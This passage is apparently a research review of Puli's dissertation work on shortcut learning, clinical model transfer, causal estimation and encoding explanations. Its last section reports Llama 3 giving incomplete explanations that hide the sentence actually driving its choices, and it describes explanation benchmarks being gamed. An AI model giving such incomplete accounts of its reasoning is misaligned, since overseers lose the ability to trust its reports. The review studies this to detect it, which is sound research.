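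Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. In their linear model, examples form clusters, and the shortcut holds in the largest ones. They proved that as the SD penalty becomes very strong, the model approaches the one that squared-error training would produce, which still favors the large clusters. In their formula, the strength of this preference depends on the spread within clusters. Suppose one cluster has 45% of the data and another 5%, with centers at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin. Their directions get weights of about 0.47 and 0.09 if the average variance is 0.5, but both weights are close to 1 if it is 0.001.

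The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. In Puli and co-authors' task, the stable feature equals the label exactly, so a model trained with squared error would also rely on the stable feature alone. In the clustered data, no weighted sum of the inputs gives every example the same margin. Margin control is therefore guaranteed to work when the stable feature is perfect, but shortcuts can survive it when that feature is noisy. Lim and colleagues conclude that the tendency of training to favour large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

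LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, extended the theory to a two-layer network. In their model, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, which no linear model can learn, while a third input is a simple shortcut. They proved that the network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Margins on the majority of examples then become large, which slows further learning and suppresses the true rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut works and 0% where it misleads.

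This result fits the view that large margins do harm, though the mechanism is different. The network trains on new samples at every step, so it can't rely on memorized noise as the linear model did. The proof also requires the share of misleading examples to approach zero. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when this share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

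In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) found that an image network relied on a misleading feature when it was easier to learn than the stable one, but not when it was harder. In their experiments, the easier misleading features showed up in the network's early layers within two passes through the data.

### Adding a second hospital's X-rays

In the tasks above, the shortcut adds no information once the stable feature is known. With X-rays, however, knowing which hospital took the image can improve a prediction if the disease is more common at one hospital than another. The shortcut then comes from the makeup of the data, so even an ideal model of the training data would use it.

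Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *When More is Less*, using four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. They trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on those images plus a second hospital's, then tested both models on both hospitals. Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, even though testing on both hospitals should favor the model trained on both. The groups were patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

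Disease rates differed widely between the collections. For instance, fluid around the lungs appeared in 40% of CheXpert images but 6% of those from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The hospital was also easy to detect. A network could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from those in the other two collections with 99.6% accuracy, using only a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the center of an image.

The researchers then checked whether the models were using a patient's hospital to predict the diagnosis. If so, adding data should raise accuracy on patients whose diagnosis matches the hospital's tendency and lower it on the others. This happened in 37 of the 47 settings where performance fell. The pattern is good evidence that the models used the hospital, because learning more about the disease itself should not lower accuracy for either group.

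Balancing the disease rates helped in 45 of those 47 settings, but the balanced data beat the single hospital's data in only 33. Balancing meant discarding images of healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate, which also made the disease more common overall. That alone could lead a model to miss fewer sick patients, so the improvement can't all be credited to removing the hospital shortcut. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where adding the second hospital had helped, probably because it threw away data.

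Many of these models performed poorly to begin with; for pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was only 16%. The study gives strong reason not to combine datasets without checking each group, but it doesn't establish when data from a second hospital will help. Compton and colleagues did find that adding data from a hospital where the disease was rarer tended to do more harm.

### Moving heart disease models between hospitals

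The coronary heart disease study in Puli's dissertation had a more encouraging result. Puli and co-authors trained models called DeepCat to estimate how long it will be until a patient develops the disease, using whatever the patient's record already contains. They used health records from Columbia University Irving Medical Center and NYU Langone Health, each with more than a million eligible patients, and tested each model at its own hospital and at the other one. The study used a broad outcome that includes angina (chest pain from reduced blood flow to the heart) and a narrow one limited to heart attacks.

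The baselines were three established risk scores: the Framingham Risk Score, the Pooled Cohort Equations and the newer PREVENT. The measure was concordance, which is roughly the share of patient pairs in which a model gives the higher risk to the patient who falls ill first, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Broad outcome, Columbia | Broad outcome, NYU | Heart attack, Columbia | Heart attack, NYU |
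|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| PREVENT | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| DeepCat trained at NYU | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| DeepCat trained at Columbia | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

DeepCat beat the best existing score by 0.03 to 0.06 even at the other hospital. But this was not a fully independent test, because the authors had used results from that hospital to choose which kinds of record each model would use. When they used only NYU's results to choose, the NYU model scored 0.782 instead of 0.809 at Columbia on the broad outcome. This still beats PREVENT's 0.75, so the choice explains only part of the advantage.

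Adding past diagnoses helped most, raising concordance by a median of 0.06 at both the home hospital and the other one, while no other kind of record added more than 0.01. DeepCat could use 669 diagnosis codes, compared with four diagnoses in PREVENT and two in each of the older scores. Adding laboratory results and vital signs, such as cholesterol and blood pressure, lowered most models' concordance at the other hospital.

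This is surprising because measurements have standard units, while diagnostic coding varies between practices. Puli suggests that a diagnosis summarizes a lasting problem, while a single test reflects one moment. Hospitals may also differ in which patients they test, so a missing result can mean different things in different places. The study did not test either explanation.

A model that transfers well can still be less accurate at a new hospital, because the patients there may be harder to predict. The study therefore compared each imported model with one trained locally, and called the difference the *T-gap*. In one case, a model's concordance differed by 0.11 between the two hospitals, but its T-gap was only 0.02. Concordance also varied by as much as 0.20 between demographic groups. It varied about as much in locally trained models, so replacing an imported model with a local one would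 not remove the variation.

Both hospital systems are in New York City and may share patients and habits of care, so the models might transfer less well elsewhere. Doctors may also have treated patients whom older scores marked as high-risk, and the treatment may have delayed their illness. A model trained on those records could wrongly learn that similar patients are safe without treatment.

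## Estimating causal effects and testing explanations

The heart disease models predict who will fall ill, which is different from estimating how a drug would affect the illness. If doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, severity is a confounder, and patients on high doses may do worse even if the drug helps.

If the records include severity, a researcher can compare equally sick patients. This requires *overlap* (or positivity), which means that some patients at every level of severity receive each dose. If the records leave severity out, an *instrumental variable* can help, which is something that changes the treatment, is unrelated to the confounder, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The doctor on duty could be an instrument if some doctors habitually prescribe more than others and patients don't choose their doctor.

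A small randomized experiment can also correct for an unrecorded confounder. Experiments avoid confounding, but their participants often differ from the patients of interest. In *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (2018), Kallus, Puli and Shalit give the example of hormone replacement therapy, where a large observational study and a smaller trial of younger, healthier women had opposite results.

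Their method first estimates treatment effects from the large dataset without removing the confounding. It then uses the experiment to model the error in those estimates as a weighted sum of recorded characteristics, and applies that correction to everyone. They tested it on 4,218 pupils from a Tennessee experiment on class size. To create confounding, they removed the higher-scoring half of small-class pupils from the larger dataset. The corrected estimates were consistently more accurate than estimates from either dataset alone. However, the correction must also hold for people unlike the experiment's participants, which cannot be confirmed from either dataset.

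### Recovering a stand-in for the confounder

Chapter 5 of Puli's dissertation covers the general control function method (GCFN), which uses an instrument to adjust for a hidden confounder. Puli and Ranganath (2019) developed the method in *General Control Functions for Causal Effect Estimation from Instrumental Variables*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2020.

The usual way to use an instrument is two-stage least squares, which predicts the treatment from the instrument and then relates the outcome to the predicted treatment. In the drug example, it would compare patients by their doctor's typical dose and ignore any adjustment for the individual patient. It relies on *separability*, the assumption that the outcome is the treatment's effect plus a separate term for everything else, including the confounder. This assumption fails if the drug helps sicker patients more.

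If a doctor who typically gives 10 mg gives one patient 14 mg, the extra 4 mg probably reflects how sick the patient was. The traditional control function method uses this difference, the *control function*, as a stand-in for severity. But it assumes separability, and it assumes that the confounder's influence on the outcome is proportional to its influence on the treatment.

Puli and Ranganath give an example where the second assumption fails. The confounder z and the instrument ε are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The treatment is t = z + ε, and the outcome is t² + z² plus noise. The control function recovers z exactly. But a regression on t² and z leaves out z², which is correlated with t², so it gives t² a coefficient of 1.25 instead of 1.

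GCFN makes neither assumption about the outcome. It constructs a stand-in, ẑ, that together with the instrument exactly determines the treatment. The instrument must also be independent of ẑ and the hidden confounder taken together. Among patients with the same ẑ, any remaining difference in dose comes from the instrument and is unrelated to severity. A researcher can therefore compare their outcomes as if doses had been assigned at random, then average over the values of ẑ.

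Without the independence condition, ẑ could be a copy of the dose. All patients with the same ẑ would then have received the same dose, so there would be no different doses to compare among them.

Comparing cases with the same ẑ may not remove the confounding, even if ẑ on its own is independent of the instrument. Suppose the instrument and the confounder are two fair coins, and ẑ records whether they match. Then ẑ is independent of each coin, and ẑ and the instrument together reveal the confounder, so they determine any treatment that depends on the two coins. But among cases with the same ẑ, the instrument reveals the confounder, so comparing those cases does not remove the confounding.

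Because the confounder is hidden, researchers can't confirm the stronger condition from the data alone. Puli and Ranganath guarantee it by assuming a form for the treatment, for example that the dose is the sum of a term that depends on the doctor and a term that depends on severity. Under that assumption, ẑ must determine the severity term. GCFN therefore makes its structural assumption about the treatment rather than the outcome, which helps when researchers know more about how doctors choose doses than about how the drug works.

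The instrument must also be strong enough to produce any dose at any level of severity. If it has only two values, and the dose depends only on the instrument and severity, then each level of severity has at most two doses, which is too few to fit a curve.

In practice, one neural network computes ẑ from the treatment and the instrument, and another reconstructs the treatment from ẑ and the instrument. Training maximizes

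average log p(t | ẑ, ε) − λ × I(ẑ; ε)

where I is mutual information, the measure of dependence that NuRD later penalized too. A third network then predicts the outcome from the treatment and ẑ.

Puli and Ranganath compared GCFN with the two older methods and with DeepIV, a neural-network version of two-stage least squares. They ran two simulations in which the true effect of a treatment t was equal to t. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over three strengths of confounding.

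| Method | Additive treatment, non-separable outcome | Multiplicative treatment, separable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GCFN | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| DeepIV | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Two-stage least squares | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Traditional control function | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The differences are large. The test treatments ranged from −1 to 1, so an estimate of no effect would have an error of 0.58. But the simulations suited GCFN, because it was given the correct form of the treatment each time. In the multiplicative case, the instrument also leaves the average treatment unchanged, so DeepIV and two-stage least squares could not use it to estimate the effect.

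GCFN had little or no advantage over other methods on simulations that other researchers had designed. On one from the DeepIV paper, with 20,000 samples, its mean squared error was at most 0.305, compared with 0.32 for DeepIV. On another, its error was 0.077, compared with 0.07 for a method called DeepGMM.

GCFN doesn't need an assumption about the treatment if enough records include the confounder. Training then pushes ẑ to match the confounder in those records. In a simulation, this did better than a regression on those records alone once they made up at least 2% of the data.

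The real-data test concerned the effect of the slave trade on how much people in Africa trust their neighbors today. In 2011, Nunn and Wantchekon used a community's distance from the sea as the instrument and estimated the effect at −0.27, with an uncertainty of 0.10. GCFN's estimate was −0.21. The agreement is only weak evidence for the method, because nobody knows the true effect. The guarantee also did not apply, because the network that reconstructed the treatment was built without assuming a particular form for it.

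### When the treatment determines the confounder

Chapter 6 covers cases where the confounder is known but overlap fails. In *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*, presented at NeurIPS 2020, Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021) studied confounders that are a function of the treatment variables.

Their main example is genetics. Researchers studying how genetic variants affect a disease have to adjust for ancestry, which influences both a person's variants and their risk. But they usually calculate ancestry from the same variants. Two people with identical variants therefore get the same ancestry value, so no dataset can show how those variants would act in someone of different ancestry. If risk rises with the ancestry value, the data are equally consistent with ancestry causing the whole increase, the variants causing all of it, or each causing part.

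One solution is to estimate a narrower effect, such as the effect of a drug's total dose instead of each separate dose. Ordinary methods then work as long as the total dose varies among people with the same confounder value.

To estimate the effect of the full treatment, Puli and colleagues assume *causal redundancy*. Write h(t) for the confounder that treatment t implies, and f for the outcome as a function of the treatment and the confounder. With the confounder's value in f held fixed, the condition is

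∇ₜf · ∇ₜh = 0

The gradient ∇ₜh is the direction in which changing the treatment changes the confounder fastest. Under the condition, a small change to the treatment in that direction has no direct effect on the outcome, so any association between that change and the outcome must come from the confounder.

Their estimator, level-set orthogonal descent estimation (LODE), uses this to find a substitute treatment that occurs with the desired confounder value. Suppose the treatment has two parts, t₁ and t₂, the confounder is h = t₁ + t₂, and the outcome is t₁ − t₂ + h. The task is to predict the outcome of treatment (3, 1) for a person with h = 0. The data contain no such person, because everyone with that treatment has h = 4.

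LODE starts at (3, 1) and changes the treatment gradually, following the gradient flow

dt/ds = −∇ₜ(h(t) − h\*)²

where h\* is the desired confounder value, here 0. Both parts fall by the same amount, so t₁ − t₂ stays at 2, and the flow ends at (1, −1). People with this substitute treatment do have h = 0, and their average outcome is 2, the correct answer. A regression evaluated at (3, 1) would give 6, because it includes the confounder's contribution of 4.

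The substitute has to be a treatment that occurs in the data, and causal redundancy is an assumption that can't be tested with the data. In genetics, the assumption is that the combinations of variants that reflect ancestry have no effect of their own on the disease. If they do, LODE will wrongly attribute that effect to ancestry.

Puli and colleagues ran two simulations of treatments with 20 parts. The confounder was a sum of the parts in one and was built from products of pairs of parts in the other. LODE estimated effects well at every strength of confounding they tried, while an uncorrected regression did poorly. LODE's error grew when the substitute treatments were rare in the data, and when the calculation took large steps or stopped before reaching the desired confounder value. Both simulations satisfied causal redundancy, and the regression had the right form for the outcome, so the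 simulations tested LODE only when its assumptions held.

The real-data test used genetic records from 11,950 people, 3,796 of whom had celiac disease. The researchers combined 50 variants that earlier studies had linked to the disease with 1,000 chosen at random from the rest. LODE selected 31 variants, including 13 of the 50. A random choice of 31 would include one or two, so LODE clearly did better than chance, though it missed most of the 50. The earlier links are statistical associations, so the test measures agreement with past research more than success at finding causes.

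The correction changed the results. The regression gave one previously reported variant a coefficient of zero, but LODE estimated that it had the same effect as a variant with a coefficient of 0.32.

### Explanations that encode the answer

A hidden variable can also mislead people about which inputs matter to a prediction. Many methods explain a prediction by selecting a few inputs that predict the label well, such as words in a review or part of a photograph. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, studied the problems that arise when the choice of inputs itself reveals the label.

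In an example with three fair coins, a, b and c, the label is a if c is tails and b if c is heads. The explanation shows only the coin that sets the label. If it shows that a is heads, someone who knows only the value of a would predict heads and be right 75% of the time. Someone who also knows how the shown coin is selected would be right every time, because showing a means c is tails. But the explanation never shows c, so when a is tails and b is heads, flipping c alone changes both the label and the coin shown, and nothing in the explanation shows why.

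This is an *encoding explanation*, one whose choice of inputs carries information about the label beyond the values of the inputs shown. Formally, let v be a set of inputs, x_v their values and y the label. Let E_v be 1 if the explanation selects v and 0 otherwise. An explanation is encoding if, with positive probability, it shows a selection v and values x_v for which

y is not independent of E_v, given x_v

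In the coin example, when a is heads, the chance that the label is heads is 100% if the explanation selects a and 50% if it doesn't. An explanation that showed c along with the coin that determines the label would not be encoding, because the displayed values would already reveal the reason for the choice. An explanation that always showed a, or that chose inputs at random and independently of the label, would not be encoding either.

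Ranganath had worked on the problem before, with Neil Jethani and others, in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). They found that some methods that learn to explain classifications of handwritten digits select a single black background pixel. The pixel's value doesn't help identify the digit, but the methods encode the digit in its location, which predicts the digit more than 90% of the time.

The coin case is harder to notice because the input the explanation shows is relevant. Puli and colleagues give a medical example in which a patient with chest pain is tested for troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal result makes heart imaging informative, while a normal result can make a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation that shows only the relevant image leaves out the blood test that made it relevant.

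### Scoring explanations

Researchers use automatic scores to compare explanation methods, but encoding can make these scores misleading. As Puli and colleagues describe them, ROAR (remove and retrain) and FRESH both test how well a model can predict the label from the inputs the explanation left out. ROAR masks the selected inputs and FRESH deletes them, and worse prediction means a better score. In the coin example, the remaining inputs are c and the coin that doesn't count, which together give no information about the label. The encoding explanation therefore gets a perfect score even though it leaves out c.

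*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) shows that ROAR can also give better scores to explanations that carry less information about a model, and that simple processing unrelated to the model often raises scores.

EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021, comes closer. It scores an explanation by the average log-probability of the true label given only the values shown, ignoring what the choice of those values reveals. Puli and colleagues proved that no encoding explanation can reach the best possible EVAL-X score. But people usually want short explanations, and a limit on length may put that score out of reach. In that case, an encoding explanation can score higher than every non-encoding one.

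Their alternative, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × average I(E_v; y | x_v)

The mutual information is zero exactly when the explanation is not encoding, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For the coins, with the α of 20 that the authors used in their experiments, the two formulas give these scores, where higher is better:

| Explanation | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
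|---|---|---|---|
| The coin that counts | Yes | −0.29 | −4.60 |
| Always a | No | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| c and the coin that counts | No | 0 | 0 |

Among explanations that show one coin, EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation highest and STRIPE-X ranks it lowest. When the two labels are equally common, a non-encoding explanation can't score below −0.69, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

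The authors proved that with a large enough α, STRIPE-X ranks any encoding explanation below any non-encoding one. But the α required depends on how strongly the explanation encodes, so a fixed value such as 20 can miss explanations that encode only slightly. STRIPE-X also relies on trained networks to estimate the probabilities. If those estimates are wrong, a large α can penalize a non-encoding explanation.

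Jennifer Hsia and colleagues had already shown in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) that EVAL-X is easy to game. They built explanations of movie reviews that deliberately encoded the model's predictions and scored 83.7% on the accuracy version of EVAL-X while showing only ten words or word fragments. Puli and colleagues found that versions based on accuracy or ranking miss more encoding than the version based on log-probabilities. This explains part of the problem, but log-probabilities also fail when explanations must be short, as the coin example shows.

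Puli and colleagues tested three scoring methods on images that each combined two pictures of cats or dogs with a colored area that determined which picture supplied the label. ROAR gave two of three encoding explanations the same score as the best non-encoding one, 0.69. EVAL-X ranked those two (both −0.41) above a non-encoding explanation that always showed the same picture (−0.61). STRIPE-X scored all three encoding explanations below the −0.69 threshold.

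They also tested REAL-X, an explanation method from the 2021 paper with Jethani. When they limited it to one quarter of the image, it always selected the relevant picture and left out the color, so it encoded too.

### Explanations from a language model

The last test used Llama 3, a language model from Meta. The researchers generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective describing the writer's day and another describing the movie. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives, playing the same role as coin c. The researchers asked Llama 3 to judge the sentiment about the movie and pick out the words that mattered, including all the words it had looked at.

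In more than 70% of the reviews the researchers analyzed, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the movie but left out the second sentence. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold. When the researchers changed only the second sentence of one review, the model selected the other adjective, so that sentence had affected its selection.

The result shows that a language model's list of important words can be incomplete even when the model is told to include everything. But Llama 3 was also told to use as few words as possible, which may have made it more likely to leave out the second sentence. The analysis covered only the five most common selections, about 8,100 reviews, and a single sentence pattern, so it doesn't show how often language models encode in ordinary use, or whether newer ones do it less.

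The definition applies to explanations that select parts of the input, which can be unhelpful even when they hide no information. Puli and colleagues give the example of a question asking who won a skiing event three years after her debut in 2021. Highlighting the words about the date doesn't show that the model had to work out the year 2024 and then recall the winner. A written explanation could set out those steps, but it could also encode the answer, and Puli and colleagues left detecting that to future work.
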